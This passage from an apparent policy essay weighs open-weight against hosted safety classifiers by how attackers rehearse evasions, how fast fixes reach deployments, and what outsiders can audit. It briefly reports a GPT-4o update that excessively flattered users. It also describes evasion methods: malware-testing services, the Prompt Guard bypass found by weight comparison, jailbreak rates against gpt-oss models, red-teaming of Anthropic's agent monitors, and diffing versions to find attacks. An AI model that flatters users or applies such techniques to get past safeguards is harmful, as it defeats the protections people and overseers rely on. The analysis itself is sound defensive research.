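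Scan4You's promise of secrecy was partly false. It checked files on its own machines, usually with the link that would have sent information about them to Trend Micro turned off. But it checked web addresses by querying Trend Micro's servers. In 2012, Trend Micro noticed computers in Latvia checking whether it already blocked certain addresses, minutes before criminals used those addresses in attacks. It recorded these queries until 2017 and shared its findings with the FBI, whose investigation led to the arrest of two operators.

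The same criminals were therefore rehearsing against both an installed defence and a hosted one, but could stop only the installed one from reporting to its vendor. A vendor can make private rehearsal less realistic by keeping an important part of its product on its own servers. Attackers who disconnect the product cannot tell whether the server-side part would catch the attack, and if they leave it connected, the vendor may learn about the attack before anyone uses it.

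Other services took Scan4You's place. On 27 May 2025, American, Dutch and Finnish authorities seized AVCheck, which Netherlands Police's *Key service for malware developers taken offline* describes as one of the largest counter-antivirus services in the world. The Record's *International operation takes down crypting sites used for testing malware* reports that they also seized Cryptor.biz, Cryptor.live and Crypt.guru in the same operation. A crypting service disguises malware so that antivirus products don't recognise it. A customer could disguise a file, test it and repeat until it passed. This is the same kind of search that researchers run on a private copy of a model, but without gradients.

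The U.S. Department of Justice's *Websites selling hacking tools to cybercriminals seized* links the sites to ransomware groups, which lock an organisation's files and demand payment. Investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the sites sold. The Dutch police set up a fake login page to warn AVCheck's users and said the investigation had produced evidence about both users and administrators. Attackers who rehearse on a rented service therefore risk exposing themselves to police, which they can avoid by running an open-weight model on their own computers.

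### Evidence from real attacks

Some malware authors have rehearsed where defenders could have watched them. In *Needles in a Haystack*, Graziano, Canali and colleagues (2015) studied Anubis, a public sandbox that ran suspicious programs in a controlled environment and reported their behavior. Anubis had collected more than 30 million samples in six years, and the team reported many cases in which malware authors had used it directly while developing their programs.

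The team also found that samples from all 12 well-known attack campaigns it checked had reached the sandbox before the public learned of the campaign, by a median of 13 months. The gap was one month for Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and 44 months for Regin, a spying tool. These dates alone do not prove that the attackers submitted the samples, since a victim or another researcher could have uploaded them. Either way, they show that a defender can hold a copy of an attack for years without recognising it. Similarly, a hosted provider gains little from storing the queries it receives if nobody finds the important ones.

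More recent evidence comes from endpoint detection and response (EDR) products, which monitor the programs on an organisation's computers and help security staff investigate and stop them. In April 2025, SentinelOne's *Top Tier Target* described how criminals get hold of EDR products, including SentinelOne's. Leaked records from the ransomware group Black Basta show that its members tested against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks. Sellers on criminal forums offer "EDR Testing-as-a-Service" and access to working installations. Other attackers gain access with stolen passwords, and some groups have offered employees of targeted companies more than $20,000 for inside help.

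Nitrogen, another ransomware group, buys licences from legitimate sellers by impersonating a real company. It uses web and email addresses that closely resemble the company's and approaches small resellers that make few checks. Uren (2025), in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked*, notes that vendors try to prevent such sales, and that criminal testing services stop their copies of security products from sending detected malware to the vendor. SentinelOne sells one of these products and sponsors Uren's publisher, so neither its account nor Uren's is fully independent. The Black Basta records are harder to dismiss because they came from the attackers.

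SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its product and cancels the access involved, which cuts leaked installations off from the rest of the system. The attacker may still have the software, but it becomes less useful as a stand-in for what a paying customer runs. Nobody can revoke downloaded weights, though they also become less representative of what defenders run once deployments move to a newer version.

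A private installation can also expose the person testing it. *TA Phone Home* (Thomas et al., 2025) describes an extortionist who had bought access to a company's network and installed an old version of Cortex XDR on virtual machines to test a tool for bypassing it. The installation was still connected to the victim's security system, which let investigators see the attacker's tools and files. Unit 42, the Palo Alto Networks research team that handled the case, says the attempted bypass failed.

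Cases like this one come to light because the attacker made a mistake, so they probably overstate how often rehearsal leaves traces. An attacker who disconnects the test machine properly gives the vendor nothing to investigate. Nobody can calculate from these cases what share of attacks criminals rehearse, but the cases show that organised criminals treat rehearsal against closed products as an ordinary business expense.

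### Whether attackers need the weights

Giovanni Apruzzese and five colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that academic research on evasion had drifted away from what criminals do. According to a summary by Eykholt and colleagues, the paper's study of a working phishing-page detector found few pages altered to fool the model. The attackers had blurred or cropped images and misspelled words, and none had used a method from the research literature. The paper also describes Facebook's spam detection, where earlier defences check for automation, improper access and other malicious activity before content reaches the final stages, so a post that could evade those final stages is useless to a spammer whose account is blocked earlier.

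If crude changes are enough, attackers gain little from white-box access. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* gives some support for this, since its alteration beat ten moderation systems without using their weights. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which covers network intrusion detection systems, repeats Apruzzese's observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It considers simple changes made without any knowledge of the model to be the most practical attack.

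The paper explains that attackers do not use gradients because they have no white-box access to the deployed model and outsiders cannot normally query it. Publishing the weights would give attackers white-box access and let them query a copy as often as they liked. Their past behaviour is therefore a weak guide to what they would do with a widely deployed open-weight model. Gradient methods also used to require skills that few people had, but AI agents can now do much of that work.

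The evidence from phishing pages may also undercount attacks that use gradients. Investigators can easily recognise a blurred logo or a misspelled word as an attempt to evade detection, but a page altered with gradients can look normal, and a page that gets past every check may never reach an investigator. The shortage of gradient-altered pages in the records suggests that they were uncommon in 2022, but does not prove that there were none.

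Attackers can get much of the benefit of a private copy without calculating gradients. Nasr and colleagues point out that someone attacking a file-type model could use nearly the same search as theirs, which tries random changes and keeps the best. Each try on a private copy takes little effort, so being able to make as many as necessary without anyone watching is a larger advantage than having gradients. An antivirus product running offline gives attackers the same advantage, although it usually reveals only a verdict, not a score.

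### The disadvantage that remains

Publishing the weights has the largest effect where few attackers could rehearse before. Let m be the chance that a deployment misses an unrehearsed attack and s the chance that it misses a rehearsed one, as before, and let r be the share of attacks that criminals rehearse. The average chance of success is then:

average success = m + r × (s − m)

Suppose m is 2%, s is 60%, and attackers would rehearse 30% of their attacks if the weights were public. On average, 19.4% of attacks on the open-weight model would succeed. The table compares this with closed models that differ only in how many attacks the attackers manage to rehearse. All figures are invented.

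| Closed model | Share of attacks rehearsed (r) | Average success | Increase if the weights become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rehearse against it | 0% | 2.0% | 9.7 times |
| Hosted, monitored, with no public scoring service | 2% | 3.2% | 6.1 times |
| Hosted, with a public scoring service | 10% | 7.8% | 2.5 times |
| Installed in a product that testing services offer | 25% | 16.5% | 1.2 times |

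The cases above are closer to the other rows than to the first, which is the one people who object to publishing a defensive model often have in mind. For antivirus products, the last row is probably the most realistic. $30 a month bought 100,000 scans across more than 35 products, so the price can't have stopped many serious criminals from rehearsing. Publishing the weights of one of those products' models would have saved them the fee and given them scores and gradients, but they could already test their files against the whole product, which is what they had to evade.

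The table holds s constant, but in practice s would usually be higher for an attacker with the exact weights than for one with a single surrogate, as the tests by Nasr and colleagues showed. Against a complete product, an attacker who has only the published model can have a lower s than one who rents a working installation, because the renter can test several of the checks around the model at once and the model alone reveals nothing about them.

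Most of this field evidence concerns malware, where vendors have to install software on millions of machines and attackers have had decades to build a market for testing against it. The closed competitors of models such as gpt-oss-safeguard and Shieldstral mostly run on providers' servers, so attackers have no product to install. The two middle rows are a better guide here, and they suggest that publishing a model's weights probably helps attackers more than it would in antivirus. The size of that advantage depends on whether the hosted alternative has a public scoring service, which OpenAI already offers for free.

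## How quickly each kind of model is corrected

Attackers can rehearse against every kind of model, so some evasive inputs will get through whichever kind a defender chooses. How much damage they do depends on how long they keep working. For a single deployment, the exposure window has three parts:

exposure window = time to notice the evasion + time to make a fix + time to install the fix

### Noticing, fixing and installing

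An evasive input raises no alarm, so defenders usually learn about it from its effects, for example when an employee reports a phishing email that the filter let through. The provider of a hosted model can receive such reports from all its customers. If it has stored their inputs, it can also search them for the same alteration to find out who else received it. OpenAI probably couldn't do this search for its moderation service, which keeps no abuse-monitoring logs. The vendor of an installed model depends on what the product sends back. The sensor in Microsoft's Edge browser, for example, reports only the pages that the model detects. The developer of an open-weight model learns about an evasive input only if the people who run the model report it.

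Making a fix takes similar work in all three cases. Someone has to collect examples, retrain the model or adjust its threshold, and check that it doesn't flag too many harmless inputs. But a hosted provider can release a rough fix within hours and improve it the next day. An open-weight developer has a reason to group fixes into occasional releases, because each release makes work for everyone who uses the model.

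The two kinds of model differ most in how quickly a correction is installed. A hosted provider replaces the model on its own servers, and every customer's next query goes to the new version. For example, Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every few minutes, it refreshes the file that defines the model's inputs and sends it to its entire network (Cloudflare, 2025).

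Installed products can update their rules for recognising attacks faster than their AI models. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explains that the company could send new rules to customers' computers at any time. The AI models on those computers change only when the customer installs a new version of the software, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

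With an open-weight model, each deployer has to hear about the new version, download it, test it and switch over.

### A worked timeline

Suppose an attacker starts using one evasive input against 1,000 deployments on day 0. The figures are invented.

| | Hosted | Installed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider or developer notices | Day 5 | Day 10 | Day 15 |
| Fix is ready | Day 10 | Day 15 | Day 20 |
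| Deployments install it | All on day 10 | 50% on day 15, 30% on day 45, 20% on day 75 | 30% on day 30, 40% on day 120, 30% on day 320 |
| Still exposed on day 60 | 0% | 20% | 70% |
| Average exposure window | 10 days | 36 days | 153 days |

For the open-weight model, installation accounts for 133 of the 153 days. If its developer had noticed the evasion on day 5, as the hosted provider did, the average would have fallen only to 143 days. The hosted model has no installation delay, so only faster noticing or fixing would help.

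### How long Google took to block phishing pages

Chrome's phishing protection was slow, even though Google controlled almost every part of it, because Google rarely found phishing sites by itself. In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues set up 490 harmless imitations of phishing sites. They reported 315 of them to Google, and desktop Chrome blocked 310, with a median delay of 88 minutes. It blocked only one of the 175 sites they did not report, although Chrome's phishing classifier was on for all of them.

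Even with central control, it was also hard to get a block to every user. The median delay on phones was three hours. Some of the sites used cloaking, which shows a harmless page to visitors that look like automated checkers. In four groups of reported sites that used cloaking, desktop Chrome blocked 139 of 140 and mobile Chrome blocked two.

The researchers repeated the test in April 2023 without reporting any sites. By then, Google had improved the classifier, and phones and desktops blocked the same sites. Among uncloaked sites with a login form, Google blocked none within 30 minutes, 10% within an hour and 51% within seven days. It blocked four of the 70 cloaked sites and none of the 70 that showed no login form at first.

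Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research that found 75% of victims reach a phishing page before browsers block it. For the sites Google did block in 2023, the median delay was 110 minutes. That is far too slow if the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes, as Google staff wrote in 2025.

These delays are for blocking individual pages, which only requires adding an address to a list. Correcting the classifier took longer. The researchers told Google about the classifier's weaknesses in February 2021. Google agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements, but the problems were still there in July, even though Google could have sent browsers a new model at any time in between. Server-side control removes most of the delay in installing a fix, but the provider still has to notice the problem and solve it.

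### How long old versions stay in use

Meta released Prompt Guard, its open model for detecting prompt injection, on 23 July 2024. Aman Priyanshu of the security company Robust Intelligence soon found a simple way to get past it. OECD's *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) dates the public report to 29 July, six days after the release. Cisco's *Bypassing Meta's Llama Classifier* warned that companies might already be using the model to protect chatbots and sensitive data.

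Meta's second version, which LLM Reference's *Prompt Guard Models by AI at Meta* dates to April 2025, came more than eight months later. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the new version resists the kind of alteration Priyanshu used and performs much better in general. On a private test where both versions wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, the old version caught 21.2% of attacks and the new one 97.5%. In a more realistic test with AI agents, the old version prevented 67.6% of attacks and the new one 81.2%. A deployer who keeps the old version therefore misses more ordinary attacks as well as rehearsed ones.

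The old version is still easy to get. In mid-2026, Microsoft's Azure catalogue still listed Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, last updated in July 2024. Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models, showed about 4.5 million downloads for it in September 2026. The larger model in the second version had 18,649 downloads in one month, according to a count from April 2026. The counts are from different dates and may cover different lengths of time, so we can't tell from them which version more people use.

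Download counts are also a poor guide to deployments. Hugging Face counts every request for certain files as a download (*Models Download Stats*) and does not deduplicate the figures by user (*Hub documentation*). An automated test that fetches a model 100 times a day can add 100 to the count each day, while a company that downloaded the model in 2024 and still runs its own copy may add nothing.

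The release histories of software projects give better evidence. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, compared successive releases of more than 300 open-source projects that use published AI models. Only 14.4% of new releases changed any of the models, while 38.1% changed at least one ordinary software library. When developers did make a change, they usually added a model and kept the old ones:

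| Type of change | Share of 1,426 model changes |
|---|---|
| Adding a model | 88.6% |
| Removing a model | 8.3% |
| Replacing one model with another | 3.1% |

The study covers models of every kind, and a project has no security reason to replace a translation model that works. About a third of the changes that developers explained were meant to fill gaps in testing, so some of the added models never ran in a finished product. Some programs automatically download updates that a developer publishes under an existing name, but the researchers did not count these updates. Meta gave the second Prompt Guard a new name, so a project that uses the first has to change its code to switch. Developers documented only 38% of their model changes, so some organisations may not know which models they run.

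People don't always update to fix security flaws either. Log4j is widely used software that records what a program does. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* reports that developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads still contained the flaw. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing this kind of risk, also found that about 95% of the vulnerable components people downloaded already had a safer version. Infosecurity Magazine's *Log4Shell Downloaded 40 Million Times in 2025* reports Sonatype's explanation that developers choose a component once and forget it, or don't realise that another component they use depends on it.

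Even a small group of deployments that update late can be worth attacking. If 130 of 1,000 deployments still ran a flawed model, an attacker could reuse an old evasive input that beats it 60% of the time and get past about 78 of them without searching for a new one.

Some open defensive models have a very large number of users who might keep running an outdated version. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) lists Falcons.ai's detector of indecent images as the seventh most downloaded model on the site. A developer can try to keep in touch with users. For example, Meta requires people to give their name and organisation before downloading Prompt Guard from Hugging Face, so it could write to them about a flaw. But its licence allows users to pass copies on, and Meta may have no way to reach the recipients.

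### Operators who make their own fix

An organisation that runs an open-weight model can add the attacks it has seen to its own training data and retrain the model without waiting for the developer. Meta publishes a tutorial for doing this with Prompt Guard, and 50 altered pages were enough to repair Chrome's image classifier against the 2023 attack. If one of the organisations in the timeline notices the evasive input in its own mail on day 5 and retrains its model by day 7, its exposure window is seven days, compared with ten for the hosted provider's customers. Until the provider acts, those customers can at most change a threshold or add a rule of their own.

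A model that takes a written policy with each input, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, can be even quicker to correct, because a change to the policy applies from the next input. OpenAI can change the policies in Safety Reasoner, its internal tool, faster than it could retrain a classifier. When OpenAI launches a new model, it often starts with a strict policy and adjusts it as it learns more about the risks. Safety reasoning can take a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches. Rewriting the policy also won't help much if the model failed to recognise the attack.

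Few organisations are likely to respond this fast. Retraining takes skilled staff and a set of harmless examples to check for false alarms, and an organisation that leaves the same model running for two years probably has neither. The fix also protects only the organisation that made it, unless it shares the examples. When the developer releases a new version, the organisation has to retrain that version too or lose the fix, which is another reason to stay on the old one. Open-weight deployments will therefore include some of the fastest corrections and many of the slowest.

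### What attackers learn from a new release

Attackers have long compared programs before and after a security update to find the flaw it fixed, then exploited that flaw against people who hadn't installed the update. They can do the same with open-weight models by running a set of harmful inputs through the old and new versions. Any input that only the new version catches may still work against deployments running the old one.

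The developer's notes can save attackers some of this work. Meta's page for Prompt Guard 2 lists the changes since the first version and names a type of attack that the new version resists better. Deployers need this information to decide whether updating is worth the effort, so omitting it would probably slow deployers more than it would slow attackers.

An attacker can also compare the weights themselves. Priyanshu found the flaw in the first Prompt Guard by comparing its weights with those of the public Microsoft model that Meta had started from, according to Vumetric's *Meta's AI safety system defeated by the space bar* (2024). An attacker using this method would not have needed a second version of Prompt Guard.

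Attackers get the corrected model on the same day as deployers and can start rehearsing against it immediately. In the timeline, the developer releases the fix on day 20, but no deployment installs it until day 30. An attacker who can find a new evasive input in less than ten days will have it ready before anyone has updated. They can then use the old input on deployments that haven't updated and the new one on those that have, or look for a single input that evades both versions.

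An attacker can also detect a change to a hosted model by resubmitting old inputs and comparing the answers. But knowing the old version's flaws is of little use once no deployment runs it. Installed models are closer to open-weight ones in this respect, because a customer can keep both versions and other customers may still be running the older one.

### When a central update goes wrong

A provider that can change every deployment at once can also spread a mistake to all of them. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew them after 78 minutes, but by then they had affected 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft figure reported in *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices* (Doan and Day, 2024). Withdrawing the rules did not repair computers that had already crashed. *Channel File 291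 Incident* (CrowdStrike, 2024) reports that it took until 29 July for about 99% of the company's Windows installations to be back online. The faulty update contained rules, not an AI model. CrowdStrike released its models more slowly and in stages, and it promised to start releasing rules in stages too.

Cloudflare's bot-detection model caused a similar failure on 18 November 2025. A database change doubled the size of the file that the model depends on, pushing it over a limit in Cloudflare's software. The company's network began returning errors instead of customers' websites. For a while, the system produced a new file every five minutes that could be good or bad, so the network kept recovering and failing again, and staff at first suspected an attack. They restored most traffic after about three hours by sending out an older file through the same system that had spread the faulty one.

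Websites on an older version of Cloudflare's software stayed up, but the model scored every visitor as definitely a bot, so any customer who blocked bots would have turned away real people. Cloudflare has since changed its systems to fall back on the last working configuration where possible, which leaves customers with a slightly outdated defence instead of none.

A staged release limits this kind of damage but lengthens the exposure window. If the hosted provider in the timeline spent a day testing its fix on a small share of customers, everyone else would be exposed for 11 days instead of 10, which is a small delay if it avoids a worldwide failure. But a day's delay would make an update against a ten-minute phishing page useless, so providers will always be tempted to send some kinds of update to everyone immediately.

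Nobody can push a faulty version of an open-weight model to every deployment. Organisations that update late can also learn from the problems of those that update early.

### Changes that outsiders cannot see

Frequent central updates also make it harder for outsiders to check how well a model works. When Google changed Chrome's text-based classifier and its threshold in September 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues had to reverse-engineer the updated code to find out why the results had shifted. After that, they retested the classifier on 100 new phishing pages each time the model changed. Because the pages changed along with the model, they couldn't be sure how much of any difference came from the model.

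Outsiders could examine Chrome's classifier on their own computers. When a hosted model changes, they see only that the same input gets a different answer. Suppose one team reports that an attack against a hosted model succeeds 60% of the time, and another team gets 30% three months later. The provider may have fixed the weakness or lowered a threshold, or one of the teams may have made a mistake. With an open-weight model, the second team could rerun the original test on the same version.

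A hosted provider could solve this problem by giving each version a dated name and keeping old versions available. But if customers could also use the old versions, some would never upgrade, and the provider would have the same trouble with outdated versions as an open-weight developer. Offering old versions only to approved researchers would avoid this.

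## What open weights let outsiders check

Someone who has downloaded a model can rerun a test on exactly the same version. They can also send it as many inputs as they like without asking anyone, test it without the filters and account checks that normally surround it, and examine or change its parameters. A hosted interface rarely allows any of this.

Permission to test matters more for defensive models than for most software, because measuring how much harmful material a model catches means sending it harmful material, which looks like an attack. In 2024, Robust Intelligence tested Prompt Guard, Meta's prompt injection detector, with 450 malicious prompts. Cisco, which now owns the company, reports that the model caught all of them in their original form. A service that closed accounts at the seventh flagged query would have closed 64 accounts during that test. A hosted provider can exempt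 researchers it approves of, but then the provider chooses who tests its model.

### Testing a classifier by itself

LatchBio, a biology software company, first tested chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. All four companies' chatbots tended to refuse routine research more often than requests that concealed a danger. LatchBio couldn't find out why, because it couldn't tell which safeguard had caused a refusal. When Mistral published Shieldstral in August 2026, LatchBio tested it and five other open classifiers in isolation.

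The test had 33 dangerous requests and 40 from legitimate research. Each classifier judged every request three times, and LatchBio took the majority verdict. Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard received a policy that told them to block help with biological weapons. The other four used their built-in categories. The last column here is the average of the first two:

| Classifier | Dangerous requests caught | Legitimate requests allowed | Average |
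|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 24% | 72% | 48% |
| Nemotron (Nvidia) | 9% | 88% | 48% |
| Shieldstral (Mistral), strictest threshold | 24% | under 50% | under 37% |
| A filter that flags nothing | 0% | 100% | 50% |

Three of these four classifiers did worse than a filter that flags nothing. Shieldstral gave the dangerous requests an average score of 0.005 and the legitimate ones 0.072. In LatchBio's test, a randomly chosen dangerous request scored higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one only about 41% of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore blocked legitimate research requests faster than dangerous ones.

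Llama Guard 4 did best, but apparently for the wrong reasons. Over the three runs, it applied its category for weapons of mass harm 34 times to legitimate research and three times to dangerous requests. It caught most of the dangerous requests under a category for misuse of code, perhaps because they contained scripts or data files. In its written reasoning, gpt-oss-safeguard usually referred to the policy and to the possibility of misuse, but in 84% of its runs on dangerous requests it concluded that the request was legitimate. A developer trying to improve the model would learn from this that it took the policy into account but applied it badly.

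The test was so small that each dangerous request counts for three percentage points, and it used only one wording of the policy. Most of these classifiers were probably not trained to handle the long files of genetic data that LatchBio pasted into the requests. LatchBio warns against drawing conclusions about the large providers' complete systems. The open classifiers had a similar fault to the hosted chatbots, so input filters are a plausible cause of the chatbots' refusals, but outsiders cannot test the providers' own classifiers separately.

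One of LatchBio's figures also looks wrong. LatchBio reports that Nemotron got about 28% of all the requests right, but the rates in the table imply 52%. Another team with the same requests could settle this by running them on the same version of the model.

LatchBio never used any model's parameters. It needed only direct access to each classifier, separate from other models, so a provider could offer the same benefit without publishing weights, as OpenAI does with its moderation service.

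### Tests outside a model's purpose

No developer can veto a test of an open-weight model, even one that uses the model in a way the developer advises against. In 2026, Cisco tested gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, although OpenAI recommends it only for classifying content and offers the ordinary gpt-oss models for conversation. Cisco tried to make each model produce prohibited content, either with a single prompt or over several turns of conversation:

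| Model | Attacks that worked, single prompt | Attacks that worked, several turns |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2% | 61.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 12.3% | 78.6% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 14.2% | 79.6% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 17.6% | 91.8% |

Cisco describes the effect of the safeguard training as mixed, but at both sizes the safeguard model did worse overall than the ordinary one. This is a reason not to use gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, though Cisco did not measure how often it misses harmful content as a classifier. Cisco acknowledges that the model is not intended for chat and defends the test by arguing that anyone can deploy it that way. It tested the models without any surrounding protections, and its post recommends a Cisco product that supplies them.

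Cisco sent the models only prompts, so this test did not need the weights either. But it mattered that Cisco could run all four models without asking OpenAI. Outsiders with that freedom run some tests that a developer would rather not see and some that readers could easily misinterpret.

### The flaw in Prompt Guard

Aman Priyanshu needed the weights to find the flaw in Prompt Guard. Priyanshu compared the model token by token with the Microsoft model Meta had started from and measured how much Meta's training had changed the numbers that represent each token. The average change was less than 0.0003. Some words common in known attacks had changed much more than others, and one group of tokens had barely changed, which suggested a gap in the training.

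An alteration that exploited the gap got 449 of the 450 malicious prompts past the model. According to SC Media's *Meta's PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, 433 of the prompts were injections and 17 were jailbreaks, which try to make a chatbot ignore its safety rules.

The alteration was simple enough that a patient tester with a hosted interface might eventually have found it, but with the weights, Priyanshu knew where to look almost at once. Robust Intelligence published its post six days after the model's release, and SC Media reports that it informed Meta in the week before the post, so the discovery took five days at most. An attacker could have made the same comparison just as quickly and kept the result secret.

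### Repairs after disclosure

On the day a company that later became a Cisco subsidiary published the flaw, it wrote that Meta was working on a fix. In a later version of the post, Cisco wrote that Meta had fixed the problem. The early fix seems to have been extra code rather than a corrected model. DragonHPC's *dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, the documentation for a third-party tool that runs Prompt Guard, describes a "hotfix" that cleans up text before the model receives it. The cleaning is on by default, but users can turn it off, and anyone who loads the model without that code doesn't get it. Meta's download page for the first version still includes a checksum file, used to verify downloads, with the date 15 July 2024 in its name. That date is before the flaw was discovered, which suggests that Meta never replaced the original weights.

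The more thorough repair came with Prompt Guard 2 in April 2025. Meta changed how the model divides text into tokens to resist this type of alteration, and added attacks that testers had found against earlier versions to the training data. It also changed the training objective to penalise the model for being too confident about some harmless prompts. Meta attributes the large rise in the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-alarm rate to this last change, so outside scrutiny can't be credited with most of it. Meta also narrowed the task to detecting explicit attempts to override instructions, dropping a broader category for embedded instructions because it had not proved useful.

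In its developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to move to the new version and describes it as a drop-in replacement. Chester's *Tokenization Confusion* (June 2025) reported harmful prompts that the new version rated 99% likely to be safe, and it mentions no fix. Meta invites people to report such weaknesses and promises to look into improvements for future versions, but doesn't commit to a date.

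Outsiders have also found flaws in closed defences, sometimes with the owner's help. In early 2026, a staff member of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic received a 26-page account of the results, while some METR staff received only a redacted version. Anthropic has since patched some of the vulnerabilities, and METR published more detailed findings in May.

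With the closed products from earlier sections, the record looks like this:

| Defence | How outsiders examined it | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | Downloaded weights, July 2024 | Extra code, then a new model in April 2025 |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Downloaded weights, June 2025 | No fix reported |
| gpt-oss-safeguard used as a chatbot | Downloaded model, 2026 | No fix reported; OpenAI already advised against this use |
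| Six open classifiers on biology requests | Downloaded models, August 2026 | No reply or fix reported |
| Chrome's text-based phishing classifier | Extracted from the browser, reported February 2021 | Problems still there in July 2021; a better classifier by 2023 |
| Rules in Palo Alto's Cortex XDR | Decrypted, reported July 2025 | Palo Alto fixed the problem |
| Anthropic's monitoring of its agents | Access by agreement, early 2026 | Anthropic patched some flaws |

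The developers of the closed defences did better in this table, but the comparison is biased in their favour. Palo Alto and Anthropic received private reports of specific weaknesses they could correct. LatchBio found that several models were poor at a whole subject, which takes a new round of training to improve. A company that ignores a private report about a hosted model may also escape notice because outsiders can't retest the model, whereas anyone can see Meta's slow progress. Seven cases are also too few to conclude much about which kind of model gets repaired more often.

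Scrutiny of a hosted model can lead to a thorough repair because the developer can withdraw the faulty version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's April 2025 update to its GPT-4o chatbot. Outsiders without access to the weights found that the update made the model flatter users excessively and encourage self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The paper notes that OpenAI has no way to withdraw gpt-oss-120b, which is downloaded more than three million times a month.

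A published result can also help when the developer does nothing. A laboratory that saw LatchBio's figures could decide not to use Shieldstral for biology requests, or could have staff check its verdicts. Customers of a chatbot with a hidden classifier don't have that choice, because they have no figures for the classifier and often don't know which one it is.

### Are queries enough for an audit?

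Auditors, who check whether a system meets some standard, can do a lot with only a customer's access. But Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that this isn't enough when the stakes are high. Nobody can test every possible input, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they miss unusual failures. They can't study an input filter separately from the model behind it. Their results depend on which questions they ask, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them correctly without fixing the underlying fault. Explanations of a model's decision are also unreliable when auditors can only vary the input.

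Gradients help auditors search for weaknesses more efficiently, just as they help attackers. They also make a failed search more informative, because a model that withstands the strongest available attack is probably harder to beat than one that an auditor failed to break by guessing.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor whose company examines algorithms through their inputs and outputs disagrees with the paper. The auditor was unimpressed by its list of limitations and considered it a product of academics writing about work that mostly happens outside academia. Google had made a similar argument in 2021, when it told the European Union that testing inputs and outputs would always verify an AI system's performance better than access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

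Much of this disagreement goes away once the auditor's question is specific. An auditor can find out whether a mail filter wrongly blocks messages from one country more than another by sending it a large sample of ordinary messages and counting the errors, and the weights would add little. Testing whether a determined attacker could get past the filter requires searching for inputs that no ordinary sample contains. Buyers of a defensive model need to know both, and querying the model is a poor way to learn the second.

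Granting deep access doesn't require publication, however. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any test they like on a model but can't copy its parameters. The company might provide a special interface, a secure room or both, backed by legal agreements like those that auditors sign in other industries. Their comparison of techniques comes to this:

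| What an auditor can do | Ordinary queries | De facto white-box access | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send test inputs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Search with gradients | No | Yes | Yes |
| Examine the model's internal activity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a copy | No | No | Yes |
| See training data, code and internal tests | No | No | No |

The last two columns differ only in the ability to keep a copy of the model, and that ability also lets an attacker search offline. The bottom row requires what the paper calls "outside-the-box" access, which publishing weights doesn't provide. For example, outsiders can run Prompt Guard 2 on their own tests, but they can't check whether Meta's training data overlapped with the private test on which the model did so well. An auditor inside a company could potentially see the data and the surrounding checks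 as well as the model, and would then know more than anyone who had downloaded the weights.

### What closed providers offer instead

The most familiar arrangement is a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who report flaws. Open-weight developers can use one too, and Meta's licence for the first Prompt Guard directs security reports to its bounty site. A bounty suits specific, demonstrable flaws, but it gives nobody a reason to measure how often a model fails overall, and participants usually have no more access than customers do. Chester could inspect how Prompt Guard 2 reacted to each part of a prompt, but says that the chatbot models behind it gave far less insight and that any bounty researcher would recognise the problem.

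Some companies also recruit outside researchers to help with their own testing. Casper and colleagues mention two such OpenAI schemes, the Red-Teaming Network and the Preparedness Challenge. As far as the public knew in January 2024, such programmes let outsiders send queries and gave them some documentation, but not the weights.

In late 2026, two large developers went further and let assessors work inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) had argued in September that testing a finished model shortly before release comes too late for some risks. It also argued that much depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place where it uses a model. Outsiders cannot check those procedures by testing downloaded weights.

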